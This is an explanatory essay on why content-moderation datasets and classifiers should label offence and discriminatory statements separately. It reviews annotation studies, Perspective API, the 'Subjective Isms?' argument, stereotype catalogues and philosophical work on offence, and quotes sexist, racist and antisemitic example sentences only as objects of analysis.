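# Offence and hateful discrimination as separate questions in content moderation

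## Offence, hate speech and how moderation systems label them

Content moderation is deciding which posts and comments a website shows, hides or deletes. On large sites, software does much of this work, and much of that software learns from examples. People called annotators label thousands of comments. A classifier, a model that assigns texts to categories or scores them, then learns the patterns that go with each label and applies them to new comments. If the labels are ambiguous, the classifier's results will be too. An annotator labelling a comment about Muslims or women may be judging whether it discriminates against them or whether it is something the annotator would rather not see, and hate speech datasets have often recorded both judgements under the same label.

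Offence is a person's reaction of outrage, disgust or affront to something said, so two people can differ in how much the same sentence offends them. A discriminatory statement expresses prejudice, a stereotype or unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, which is a trait such as race, religion, sex, disability or sexual orientation that a law or rule protects from discrimination. A stereotype is a widely shared belief about what members of a group are like or how they ought to behave. A statement can be discriminatory whatever its tone. Some authors call such statements "isms". In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue that whether a statement is an ism doesn't depend on how much it offends a particular reader.

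Hate speech is harder to define. International human rights law has no universal definition of it, according to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*. The UN's working definition covers any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of their race, religion, gender, nationality, descent or another aspect of their identity. This includes much more than incitement to violence, and it does not require anyone to take offence. But a paragraph away, the same page gives the everyday meaning of "hate speech" as "offensive discourse" aimed at a group or individual.

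Definitions of hate speech also differ in what they cover. The UN's excludes remarks about states, public officials and the tenets of a faith. *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), a collection of 10,000 Persian tweets, includes hostility based on politics and occupation as well. One of its sample hateful tweets, from 2019, refers to "beasts like Trump" and his supporters. The UN's definition would not cover the part about Trump, who was president at the time. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 datasets and found that 23 (17%) reported no definition of what they were labelling, so readers cannot check what those datasets count. Another 71 borrowed a definition from earlier work, and 41 wrote their own. Legal definitions also vary by country.

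### Rude, discriminatory, both or neither

The cleanest illustration comes from research on sexism. Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, built a labelling scheme out of the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexist attitudes. Their annotators answered two questions about each text, one about the opinion it expressed and one about its wording. All four combinations occur:

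| | Discriminatory | Not discriminatory |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncivil wording** | "A slut's place is in the kitchen" | "Are you fucking stupid?" |
| **Civil wording** | "Men are better leaders than women" | "I love pizza but I hate hotdogs" |

Offence is a reader's reaction, so the table's rows, which describe the civility of the text, only approximate it. Many people will take more offence at the polite sentence about leaders than at the swearing. Wording can also discriminate without expressing an opinion, so Samory and colleagues divided uncivil wording into attacks on people because of their sex, such as gendered name-calling, and abuse unrelated to sex.

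Five crowdworkers labelled each text after taking a test to check that they understood the scheme. Researchers measure agreement between annotators with a score such as kappa, which corrects for chance matches. If $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, then $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, so 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators match on 90% of comments, and chance alone would give 80%, their kappa is 0.5.

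Samory and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 for wording and 0.62 for content. This is some evidence against the view that people judge discrimination more consistently than offence, although spotting foul language is easier than reporting one's own reaction to it. The study also found that earlier labels had badly mixed the two. The team relabelled 678 tweets that previous researchers had all marked as sexist, and found only 278 of them sexist. In one of the others, the writer hoped that somebody called Kat would get hit by a bus, which is nasty but has no evident connection with Kat's sex.

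### From a comment to its removal

If someone comments "Men are better leaders than women" under a news article about an election, whether the comment stays up depends on choices other people made long before.

The first is which texts the researchers collected to train the classifier. According to Wang and colleagues, 73 of the 135 datasets relied at least partly on keyword searches. A search for slurs returns many rude comments and almost no polite stereotypes, so the resulting training data may not include any sentences like this one.

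A reader's preferences affect labels most directly through the question annotators are asked. Asked whether the sentence is offensive, an annotator who agrees with it, or who has seen much worse, can honestly answer no. The same annotator has less room for preference when the question is whether the sentence expresses a stereotype about women, though still some. Preferences about moderation itself also affect labels. *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* (2021), a survey study of how people rate comments, found that participants' attitudes towards filtering online discussion correlated with whether they called a comment toxic. Personal experience of harassment also correlated with these ratings, and this is not merely a matter of taste, because someone who has been a target may recognise an attack that others miss.

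The researchers then merge the annotators' answers. For ParsHate, three native speakers of Persian labelled every tweet following written guidelines, and Bokaei and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote and discussion. The annotators' kappa for hate was 0.69. Under a plain majority vote among three, two annotators who see nothing wrong with the sentence about leaders outvote the one who objects, and the training data contain no record of the objection.

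Developers train a model on these merged labels, then test it on labelled texts that they held back. The usual measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low when either is low. Precision (P) is the share of comments flagged by the model that annotators also flagged, and recall (R) is the share of comments flagged by annotators that the model also flagged. Existing Persian models reached an F1 of 79% on ParsHate. Because F1 measures only agreement with the annotators, a model trained and tested on labels that mix offence with discrimination gets a high F1 by mixing them in the same way.

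The model gives each new comment a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the website picks a threshold. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for comment sections, warns the user and rejects any comment whose toxicity score exceeds 0.8, unless the site's owner changes that default. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes less strict tools that only nudge the commenter before posting, sort the queue for human moderators, or publish low-scoring comments without review. The threshold reflects the publisher's preference and can be changed by anyone with access to the settings, but no setting changes the annotators' preferences that the model has learned.

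### How Davidson and colleagues split hate from offence

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, the best-known early attempt to separate offence from hate speech, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) objected that earlier classifiers treated nearly any message containing an offensive word as hate. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that is meant to derogate, humiliate or insult its members.

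They started from a list of words and phrases compiled by Hatebase, a website where internet users record terms they regard as hate speech. They searched Twitter for those terms, found 33,458 users who had used them, and downloaded those users' timelines, 85.4 million tweets in all. From these they drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a term from the list. Workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower put each tweet into one of three classes: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The workers were given the definition and told to consider context and not to treat any single word, however offensive, as proof of hate speech. At least three people coded each tweet, and the majority decision determined its label. This produced labels for 24,802 tweets.

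The coders labelled only 5% of the tweets as hate speech, 76% as merely offensive and 16.6% as neither, a sign that a list of bad words is a poor guide to hate speech. CrowdFlower reported 92% agreement, but the coders were unanimous on only about two thirds of the tweets. They all agreed on roughly seven in ten of the offensive tweets but only about one in four of the hateful ones (1.3% of the sample, out of the 5% labelled hateful). Hate speech, the category the exercise was meant to identify, was therefore much the hardest for them to agree on.

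The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that used short word sequences, grammatical patterns, sentiment and readability. Its overall F1 was 0.90, but for hate speech alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51. The gap is mostly because hateful tweets are much rarer than offensive ones. Of every 1,000 tweets, about 50 are hateful and 760 are offensive. The model catches about 30 of the hateful tweets, but it also wrongly labels 5% of the offensive ones, or 38, as hate speech. Even this low error rate means that more than half of the tweets it labels as hate speech are something else. Davidson and colleagues describe training the final model on the full dataset and then using it to label those same tweets, so these figures may overstate its performance.

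The model did best on tweets containing many racist or homophobic slurs. It labelled as harmless a tweet saying that people who are not Anglo-Saxon Protestants have no right to be alive in the United States, because the text contained no slur against a particular group. It also labelled a tweet praising "an openly queer actor" as hateful or offensive. Some of the mistakes were made by the coders, who had marked as hateful a tweet that asked why nobody boycotted the "racist" team name Redskins, apparently because they skimmed it and saw the slur.

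The human coders, rather than the model, introduced one pattern: they tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful but words that demean women as only offensive. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that their classes reflected subjective biases, and in this case what the coders were used to hearing clearly influenced the labels.

The scheme also cannot label a tweet as discriminatory but inoffensive, and better coders would not have changed that. Its three classes run in order of severity, from neither through offensive to hateful, and each tweet gets only one. "Men are better leaders than women" does not fit naturally into any of them. It contains no hatred and arguably no intent to insult, so a careful coder could well have called it neither. Separating hate from offence in this way only gives a finer scale of how bad a tweet is, whereas the table above uses two separate questions.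 The model is now outdated, but the paper is still cited, for example in the account of how automated moderation took hold in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

### The toxicity score

Perspective API was designed to measure toxicity rather than hate. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 as a free web service: a website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one whose rudeness, lack of respect or unreasonableness will probably push people out of the conversation. This definition reflects the concern behind the project, that abuse drives people into silence. Rieder and Skop recount that the project grew out of a meeting with women whom the Gamergate harassment campaign had targeted.

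Perspective's toxicity score is built to predict how readers will react to a comment. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reported that between 3 and 10 people rated each comment in a dataset Jigsaw released for training such models, and that if 7 out of 10 called a comment toxic, a model might predict a 70% likelihood that a reader would find it toxic. This method does not refer to protected characteristics. Perspective has a separate score for "identity attack", but most research using Perspective keeps only the toxicity score.

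Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found its scores less reliable than they appear. Under the published definition, a toxic comment is both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions to annotators required only one of these. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a test set that was half toxic, unlike real comment sections, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that eight in ten readers would object. Researchers then chose their own thresholds for labelling comments toxic, often without reporting them. The assumption that toxic comments drive people away is also doubtful, since in one experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, removing toxic posts from social media feeds made users spend less time there.

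The misuse most relevant to hate speech is treating the toxicity score as a measure of it. Hartmann and colleagues found studies that did this without mentioning that toxicity and hate speech differ. The sexism data show how much they differ. When Samory and colleagues used the toxicity score to detect sexist tweets, it did worse than every other method they tried, including a crude rule that flagged any text containing a gendered word such as "mother" or "waitress".

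Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It will not directly help sites move to a replacement, and it gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the closure. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets so that researchers can keep studying it after it shuts down.

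## The argument that hate does not depend on who is offended

Perspective's toxicity score estimates how readers will react to a comment. Cercas Curry and colleagues argue that even an accurate estimate cannot settle whether the comment is hateful. Their position paper contains no experiment. In it, they criticize how researchers in natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language) often respond when annotators disagree about whether a text is hateful. These researchers conclude that hatefulness is subjective, and so treat every annotator's answer as equally valid. Cercas Curry and colleagues accept this approach for tasks such as judging the mood of a text, but object that applying it to racism gives a racist annotator's view of racism the same standing as any other.

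### From shared stereotypes to a test for hate

Stereotypes are created by groups, though an individual can hold one. Cercas Curry and colleagues base this claim on work by the social psychologist Alexander Haslam and his co-authors, who held that stereotypes emerge when people act as members of a group. Members see their own group as more uniform, expect to agree with each other, and feel pressure to do so. As a result, people in the group know the stereotype even if they reject it. Because the belief is shared, researchers can observe it, and psychologists have catalogued the gender stereotypes of particular cultures. Sharing also makes a stereotype more harmful, since a whole group acting on a prejudice does more damage than one person.

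Offence is private by comparison, because only annotators themselves know how offended they are. Following the philosopher Andrew Sneddon, Cercas Curry and colleagues say that people feel offence most strongly about what matters to them. For example, an American is more likely than a European to take offence when someone burns the American flag.

They conclude that whether a statement is hate speech depends on whether it contains a stereotype, not on how a reader reacts. The sentence "Men are better leaders than women" ranks one sex above the other whether an annotator agrees with it, shrugs at it or finds it infuriating. The European Institute for Gender Equality, an EU agency, similarly defines sexism with reference to beliefs about "the fundamental nature of women and men" and the roles they should play, and does not mention anyone's reaction.

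The premises alone do not show that hate is independent of who is offended. If stereotypes are public and offence is private, they are different things, but someone could accept that and still define hate speech by its effect on the people it targets. Cercas Curry and colleagues supply the missing step with a definition, adopting the UN's wording and adding that it includes subtle stereotyping. Their conclusion therefore depends partly on their choice of definition, which has some awkward results.

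Taken literally, a test for "the presence of a stereotype" leaves out plain hatred. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) evaluated language models on HateCheck, a published suite of test sentences for hate speech detectors. One of its hateful sentences is "Women are just so sickening", which conveys loathing but hardly any widely shared belief about what women are like. Cercas Curry and colleagues can include it because their isms also cover prejudice and discrimination. The phrase makes most sense as shorthand for stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination together.

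The literal test is also too broad. For *SAFARI*, Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026) asked 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa for stereotypes common in their countries. Of the 3,534 they collected, 327 were about professions, such as that police officers take bribes or that politicians lie. Few people would call these hate speech, so the test also has to require a protected characteristic.

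### What "orthogonal" means

Cercas Curry and colleagues call hate and offence "orthogonal". A footnote explains that they mean this in a philosophical sense, for concepts that "differ in scope, content, and purpose". The usual statistical sense, that two quantities are uncorrelated, would be implausible here because racist statements offend a lot of people. The paper doesn't spell out the three differences, but its argument suggests them. The scope differs because people can take offence at almost anything, while an ism, such as racism, always concerns a group. The content differs because an ism is a belief or practice and offence is a feeling. The purpose differs because people use a label for discrimination to identify unequal treatment, and a label for offence to record what someone would rather not see.

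On this definition, even a strong correlation between offence and hate would not refute the argument. It would still matter to engineers, because collecting both labels would waste money if they nearly always coincided.

Stereotypes are not always offensive. In *SeeGULL*, Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) used language models to generate pairings of a nationality with a trait, then asked three people living in the region whether each pairing was a commonly held opinion, stressing that they were not asking whether the annotators agreed with it. Other raters, all in North America, scored how offensive each trait would be as a generalisation about a group, from −1 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive). All three residents, and three annotators from the region who had moved to North America, recognised both "Italians are gangsters" and "Greeks are proud" as stereotypes. "Gangsters" scored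 4 for offensiveness and "proud" scored −1.

*SeeGULL Multilingual* (2024) extended the catalogue to 23 combinations of language and country. The share of stereotypes with an average rating of at least "somewhat offensive" was highest in Italy, at 23%, and lowest for Hindi in India, at 2%. Raters scored traits rather than real comments about real people, so these figures probably understate the offence such remarks cause in use. Even so, raters did not find most of the catalogued stereotypes offensive.

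This supports separating the two concepts, but it also suggests that the test is too broad. If a stereotype about a nationality is enough to make a statement hate speech, then "Greeks are proud" is hate speech.

### Benevolent and scientific prejudice

Cercas Curry and colleagues would accept part of that result. They identify two kinds of prejudice that remain socially acceptable and that annotators are likely to miss.

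Benevolent isms sound like compliments. Many people in Western countries, for example, regard Asians as high achievers. Cercas Curry and colleagues point out that this stereotype leads people to resent Asians for achieving too much and to believe they lack social skills, and that it can hurt individuals who feel they fall short of it. They give "women need to be protected" as another example. A detector built to find only claims of inferiority would miss these statements, and so would one built to find offence, because the people who make them often mean them kindly and many readers take them that way.

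The examples are persuasive, although one label is odd. The paper lists neosexism as a benevolent stereotype, but a second paper that Gavin Abercrombie also co-wrote treats it as hostile. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) describes neosexism as continued discrimination against women, together with the belief that feminism has put men at an unfair disadvantage.

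Scientific isms use biology, and evolution in particular, to justify a stereotype. For example, someone might say that women are naturally more nurturing because of the roles men and women had in prehistory. Cercas Curry and colleagues reply that studies of hunter-gatherer societies cast doubt on this picture of the past. They also describe the usual defence of such claims, that a generalisation from biology cannot be sexist because nobody can accuse nature of sexism. The defence is weak because the accusation is against the person who generalises, not nature.

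A harder case is a well-supported average difference that happens to match a stereotype. Cercas Curry and colleagues say that isms are "not necessarily factual", which leaves open that some have a factual basis, and they do not explain how to tell a finding from a prejudice. Jha and colleagues partly answer this by noting that data may associate women with both breast cancer and nursing, but only the association with nursing is a common stereotype. This distinction shows that the medical statistic is not a stereotype, but it does not settle the sentence "most nurses are women", which is true in many countries and close to the stereotype. The European definition helps more. A sentence about how many nurses are women is not about women's nature or proper role, whereas "women are made for nursing" is. In real comments people often move from one claim to the other, and an annotator will have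 to decide which the writer meant.

Calling "women need to be protected" hate speech stretches the term well beyond ordinary usage, and many laws and platform rules penalize hate speech. "Discriminatory statement" fits the benevolent cases much better, and the argument seems to hold without the stronger term.

### What separation would allow

The paper discusses the consequences of this argument only in a short ethics statement at the end, though they are the main reason for anyone outside the field to care about it. Cercas Curry and colleagues say that separating offence from hateful discrimination lets marginalised communities name the discrimination they face "without also making determinations on whether discriminative messages should be moderated". A site could label the remark about protecting women as sexist and leave it up. If labelling a statement as discriminatory always led to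 its removal, annotators who dislike censorship would have a reason to withhold the label.

Regulators could ignore offence altogether and judge whether a statement is discriminatory on its own merits. On this account, they would still have to consider the society in which someone makes the statement, because whether a sentence carries a stereotype depends on that society. They would not consider how many people complained.

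Individuals would still choose what to see. A user who hates swearing could hide "Are you fucking stupid?" even though it is not discriminatory. That choice would not affect what counts as an ism, and Cercas Curry and colleagues say that individuals should not define isms for themselves.

The practical advice for researchers is to label isms and offence as separate categories. Deciding which discriminatory statements a site should remove requires a further argument about harm, which the paper does not make.

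### Do annotators disagree only about offence?

Cercas Curry and colleagues write that if isms are not subjective, then the differences between individual annotators are "symptoms of disagreement on the degree to which isms offend" them. This is the most testable claim in the paper, but they also give reasons to doubt it. They say that annotators without the relevant lived experience may fail to recognise an ism, and that people avoid applying the label to statements they agree with. In both cases, the annotators would be disagreeing about whether an ism is present.

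People agree fairly well on which stereotypes exist. For *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a test of bias in language models, Bangladeshi students judged which group each documented stereotype referred to. Their agreement ranged from 0.56 to 0.80 in English and from 0.62 to 0.88 in Bangla, measured by AC1, a statistic related to kappa but more reliable when most answers fall into one category. *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (2025) reports that about 40% of nationality-trait pairs received the same score from everyone who rated them.

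The SeeGULL results are less encouraging. Of the 7,750 pairings that at least one of three residents recognised as stereotypes, all three recognised only 1,171, or 15%. Some of the shortfall comes from the design, because the annotators covered whole regions of the world and someone in one European country may never have come across a stereotype about another. But the low agreement still suggests that people know the stereotypes around them less uniformly than the theory implies.

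Agreement falls much further when annotators decide whether a particular text is prejudiced. Jiang and colleagues had 43 crowdworkers in the UK relabel 1,600 texts from two datasets of sexism and misogyny, with up to 23 people labelling each text. The workers received the relevant parts of the original guidelines, which define sexism and misogyny and include no question about offence. Their agreement score was 0.02, practically the level expected by chance. Majority votes matched the original labels on 71% of texts, compared with about 60% expected by chance.

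The workers' attitudes predicted their answers. Carelessness would not explain that pattern, although a score that low suggests some workers may have been careless. Workers who strongly favoured hierarchies between social groups labelled fewer texts as sexist, as did those who scored high on hostile neosexism. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these workers shared the beliefs expressed in the texts. Workers with high scores for authoritarianism, meaning attachment to tradition and convention, labelled more texts as sexist, although the effect was not significant among those with the very highest scores. An effect of gender disappeared once the researchers corrected for running several tests.

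Other studies found similar problems. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), annotators read texts in African American Language and judged whether each appeared to reinforce stereotypes. Their agreement was indistinguishable from chance (a kappa of 0.009), while their agreement on whether the dialect was present reached 0.75 when the researchers reduced the answers to yes or no. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports agreement of 0.40 (AC1) on whether a text was stigmatising at all. In one round, three experienced annotators reached 0.62. When a new annotator joined, agreement between that person and the two who had stayed was about 0.1.

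Annotators disagree about more than offence. The argument is that because a culture's stereotypes can be catalogued, whether a statement contains one is a matter of fact. But someone also has to interpret the statement and match it to an entry in the catalogue, and much of the disagreement seems to arise at that step.

The best reply is that disagreement does not make a question subjective. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) notes that annotators disagree even about parts of speech and medical diagnoses, yet nobody concludes that diagnoses are subjective. Cercas Curry and colleagues also say that isms have unclear borderline cases and that dataset builders tend to focus on them, so disagreement in datasets may exaggerate disagreement in general. Training also helps. Samory and colleagues' annotators, who had to pass a test first, agreed far more about sexist content than the 43 crowdworkers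 did.

This reply is reasonable, but if researchers can attribute every disagreement to offence, inexperience, self-interest or a borderline example, no annotation result could count against the claim that there is a fact to find. To make the claim testable, its defenders would have to say in advance how closely competent annotators should agree on clear cases.

### Quoting a stereotype to rebut it

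Counterspeech often repeats what it opposes. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, pair the statement "Jews are born greedy" with a reply explaining that this claim comes from medieval stereotypes and has nothing to do with how Jews handle money. The reply contains the stereotype word for word. If containing a stereotype is enough to make a text hateful, the reply is as hateful as the original statement.

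Philosophers call this the difference between using words and mentioning them. The person who writes "Jews are born greedy" uses the sentence to make a claim, and the person who replies mentions it to deny it. Quotation marks help readers tell the two apart, but people often leave them out online.

Gligorić and colleagues found that detectors do make this mistake when they tested several on counterspeech written by experts. Perspective's identity attack score wrongly flagged 21% of it as hateful, GPT-3.5 Turbo 11% and GPT-4 9%. Quotation marks seemed to make errors more likely. GPT-4 flagged 29% of the replies that contained them and 7% of the rest, although few replies contained any, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers explained the distinction to GPT-4, gave it examples and asked it to reason step by step, its false alarm rate fell from 8.9%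 to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80% to 78%.

A written definition of hate speech is not enough by itself. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that three older open models, each given a range of definitions, wrongly flagged between 77% and 94% of the HateCheck sentences that quote hate to condemn it. Newer models have probably improved. The four that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 each had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) of at least 0.953 on HateCheck. This means none of them flagged more than about 9% of the harmless sentences, although many of the remaining errors could still involve quotation.

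Cercas Curry and colleagues could reply that the rebuttal contains an ism but that nobody has to remove it. They take a similar view of gendered slurs, which they consider out of place in a public debate but acceptable in academic work on swearing. But this would still label a person's defence of Jews as antisemitic, and a researcher counting antisemitic posts would include it.

A better test would count a statement as discriminatory if it expresses a stereotype, meaning that it puts the stereotype forward or relies on it. This test is harder to apply, because annotators have to judge the writer's stance and writers can disguise it. Gligorić and colleagues warn that harmful content could spread by taking the form of counterspeech. But the claim that hate does not depend on who is offended still holds, because a writer's stance towards a stereotype is separate from how offended a reader is.

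### Can a society be wrong about discrimination?

Cercas Curry and colleagues treat isms as relative to a culture, not as objective in the way that a person's height is. They distinguish this relativism, where a culture or society sets the standards of judgement, from subjectivity, where the only valid knowledge comes from personal experience. They suggest that humour may be subjective, while beauty, like isms, is culturally defined. Whether a statement is an ism has a correct answer, but the answer depends on the place and can change over time.

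Cercas Curry and colleagues attack a stronger view of subjectivity than their opponents need to hold. A researcher can keep every annotator's label because nobody yet knows which is right, without believing that each person has their own truth. Some researchers do hold something close to the stronger view. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026), a study of personalised moderation, treats each hate speech label as a valid expression of an individual's perspective and rejects the idea that a label could be wrong by an objective standard. This is a form of perspectivism, which keeps differing labels as valid views instead of merging them into one correct answer. Jiang and colleagues also call their approach strongly perspectivist. Abercrombie worked on both that paper and the one by Cercas Curry and colleagues, and so has been on both sides of this question within a year.

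A well-known problem with relativism is that if a society's norms determine what counts as discrimination, then a society that sees nothing wrong with its treatment of women is not sexist, and a reformer who says otherwise is mistaken.

This objection fails if culture determines only which stereotypes exist, as Cercas Curry and colleagues sometimes imply. In a country where everybody believes that women cannot lead, the belief is a stereotype that an observer can record, even if nobody there would call it sexist. Elsewhere they write that isms "encode norms" and that communities have to negotiate the borders of what is acceptable, which suggests that culture also determines which stereotypes are wrong, and in that case the objection succeeds.

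Cercas Curry and colleagues describe benevolent and scientific prejudices as "socially acceptable isms", which favours the more modest claim because it implies that a prejudice can be socially accepted and still be an ism. But the modest claim does not explain why anyone should object to stereotypes about protected groups. Explaining that requires a moral premise that holds regardless of local norms. They come close to supplying one when they list the harms that isms can do to the people they target, to relations between communities and to public order.

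The problem is also practical, because classifiers learn from the societies whose norms are in question. Wang and Song took 421 HateCheck sentence templates and changed only the group named in each. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about six other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 missed the statement about women in 30 templates. In 22 of these, its explanation described the statement as personal dislike or as not being about women as a group, although it identified the same words as an attack on a group when they referred to another group. Davidson and colleagues' coders similarly treated demeaning words for women as merely offensive in 2017. If prevailing norms were the measure of sexism, it would be hard to call either the model's or the coders' judgements errors.

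### Whose norms count in a divided society?

HateCheck also includes the sentence "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country," which it classes as hateful. Hy4 classed it as legitimate political commentary on immigration policy, and in many countries a large part of the electorate would agree with Hy4. Social norms cannot settle how to class the sentence, because people in the same society disagree about it.

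Cercas Curry and colleagues can reply that people can recognise a belief without sharing it. Voters on both sides may know the stereotype that immigrants are unfit to govern, including those who think it is true, and this is why Jha and colleagues asked annotators about common opinions rather than their own. The reply works well for crude stereotypes but less well for the sentence about immigrants in government, because knowing that the stereotype exists doesn't settle the dispute over whether the sentence expresses it or makes a political point.

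Norms also vary from place to place. When Jha and colleagues asked about the stereotype that Indians smell bad, none of the three annotators living in South Asia recognised it, but all three South Asians living in North America did. Two of the three annotators in East Asia recognised "Japanese people are greedy" as a stereotype, while none of those who had moved away did. A moderator could track where each stereotype is current, as SeeGULL does, but would still have to choose which place's norms to apply when a person in Delhi writes a comment about Indians that a person in Toronto reads.

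Definitions differ in the same way. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2024) compares definitions from different cultures and fields, and gives the example of a sentence directing a homophobic slur at "collectivists", which is hate speech under one definition but not under another. It recommends fitting the definition to its cultural, legal or academic context. Cercas Curry and colleagues similarly call for continuing negotiation with the communities concerned. Neither paper specifies who should decide when communities disagree, and on a large website the company will decide in practice.

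### Every definition has a maker

In their survey of 135 datasets, Wang and colleagues cite the call to separate isms from offence, but they are more sceptical about any single definition. They argue that every definition of hate speech is what the sociologist Max Weber called an "ideal type", a deliberately simplified picture that an observer constructs to make sense of something complicated. It emphasises what the observer thinks important, so it always reflects the observer's frame of reference. They think this is true even of the written guidelines that researchers use to keep annotators' opinions out. They want researchers to record the assumptions behind their chosen definition instead of looking for a complete one.

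The stereotype test is itself an ideal type, so it fits some cases better than others. Wang and colleagues note that earlier definitions overlooked antisemitic conspiracy theories, which often make coded claims of global control without using slurs. The stereotype test catches these easily, but it is less suited to hatred that expresses no stereotype, such as the HateCheck sentence about women.

The survey's counts show that existing definitions are far from meeting this test. Of the definitions that researchers reported, 60% specify a basis for hate, such as an identity or membership of a group. The other 40% specify none, so annotators who follow them are given no basis for telling discrimination from general abuse. The survey's detailed table shows that 47% refer to the speaker's intent and 36% divide hate speech into subtypes, although its main text swaps these two figures. The references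 to intent create a different mismatch, since a benevolent stereotype usually comes with no intent to harm.

The survey also sorts the datasets by the kind of answer that annotators could give:

| Label structure | What the annotator does | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Answers one yes-or-no question | 34 |
| Multi-class | Picks one of several exclusive classes | 24 |
| Multi-label | Marks every label that applies | 4 |
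| Hierarchical | Answers a broad question, then narrower ones | 54 |
| Parallel | Answers several independent questions | 7 |

Of the 54 hierarchical datasets, 43 start with a yes-or-no question. If that question is whether the text is offensive, an annotator who answers no to "Men are better leaders than women" never reaches any question about groups, and the dataset records the sentence as harmless.

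Only 11 of the surveyed datasets, those with multi-label or parallel structures, have a format that would let annotators mark discrimination and offence independently, and even these do not necessarily include both labels. One of the parallel datasets, for example, has separate labels for how direct a text is, what kind of hostility it shows, what it targets, which group it concerns and what sentiment it arouses. Samory and colleagues' two-question scheme also allows independent marking but is counted under another format, so 11 is a slight undercount. Even so, about nine in ten of the surveyed datasets cannot be used to measure how often annotators see discrimination without taking offence, the evidence Cercas Curry and colleagues would most need.

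## Offence and equal standing in moral philosophy

Philosophers have debated whether the difference between offending people and wronging them matters, mostly while asking what the criminal law may forbid. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that only harm to others can justify restricting a person's freedom. Joel Feinberg thought this too strict. In *Offense to Others* (1985), the second volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, he argued that sparing people shock or disgust always counts in favour of a ban, though other considerations often outweigh it.

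### Feinberg's balancing test

Feinberg's idea of offence is much broader than outrage at something said. His list of offended states, reproduced in a set of MIT OpenCourseWare study questions, includes disgust, shame, irritation and boredom. As Brubaker recounts in a 1986 review of *Offense to Others*, Feinberg introduces these states through an imaginary bus ride with 31 unpleasant scenes, from fingernails scratching a tablet to mourners who mockingly smash the face of a corpse. He expects most readers to favour a law against some of this conduct after imagining the ride, even though it injures none of the passengers.

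To decide which conduct the law may restrict, Joel Feinberg adapts the law of nuisance, which people use against noisy or foul-smelling neighbours. He weighs the seriousness of the offence against the reasonableness of the conduct. Seriousness depends on how intense and widespread the offence is, how long it lasts, how easily people can avoid it, and whether they chose to expose themselves to it. Reasonableness depends on how much the conduct matters to the person doing it, its value to society, the kind of place where it happens, whether the person could do it elsewhere with less offence, and whether the motive is spite.

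The test gives weight to offence whether or not it is justified, which Brubaker finds troubling. Suppose that most people in a prejudiced town are disgusted when a mixed-race couple hold hands. The test treats their disgust as a genuine reason for a ban. It still reaches the right result, but only because the couple's freedom to show affection outweighs their neighbours' prejudice.

People can be offended by acts they never witness. Most would be outraged to learn that a neighbour was mutilating corpses behind closed doors. Feinberg calls this profound offence. People object to scratching fingernails because the noise bothers them, whereas the mutilation bothers them because they already think it wrong. Feinberg concludes that their real complaint is about immorality, and that a liberal state cannot punish an act for being immoral if it violates nobody's rights. He makes exceptions for people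 with a personal stake, such as a dead man's widow, and for conduct that someone advertises too blatantly to ignore. Brubaker objects that this will persuade only committed liberals, because Feinberg has ruled out the complaint by definition.

People object to racist speech mostly because they think it is wrong, so their offence resembles what Feinberg calls profound offence. His balancing test takes into account how upset they are, but not their belief that the speech is wrong. If racist speech wrongs its targets, the argument for restricting it has to rest on something other than the offence principle.

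### Waldron on dignity and assurance

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron tries to provide that argument in *Dignity and Defamation* (2010), where he defends the kind of hate speech laws found in Europe, Canada and New Zealand as laws against defaming groups. He expanded the argument in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He considers the term "hate speech" doubly misleading, because "hate" draws attention to the speaker's emotions and "speech" to the spoken word. He is concerned with material that people publish or display and that stays in view.

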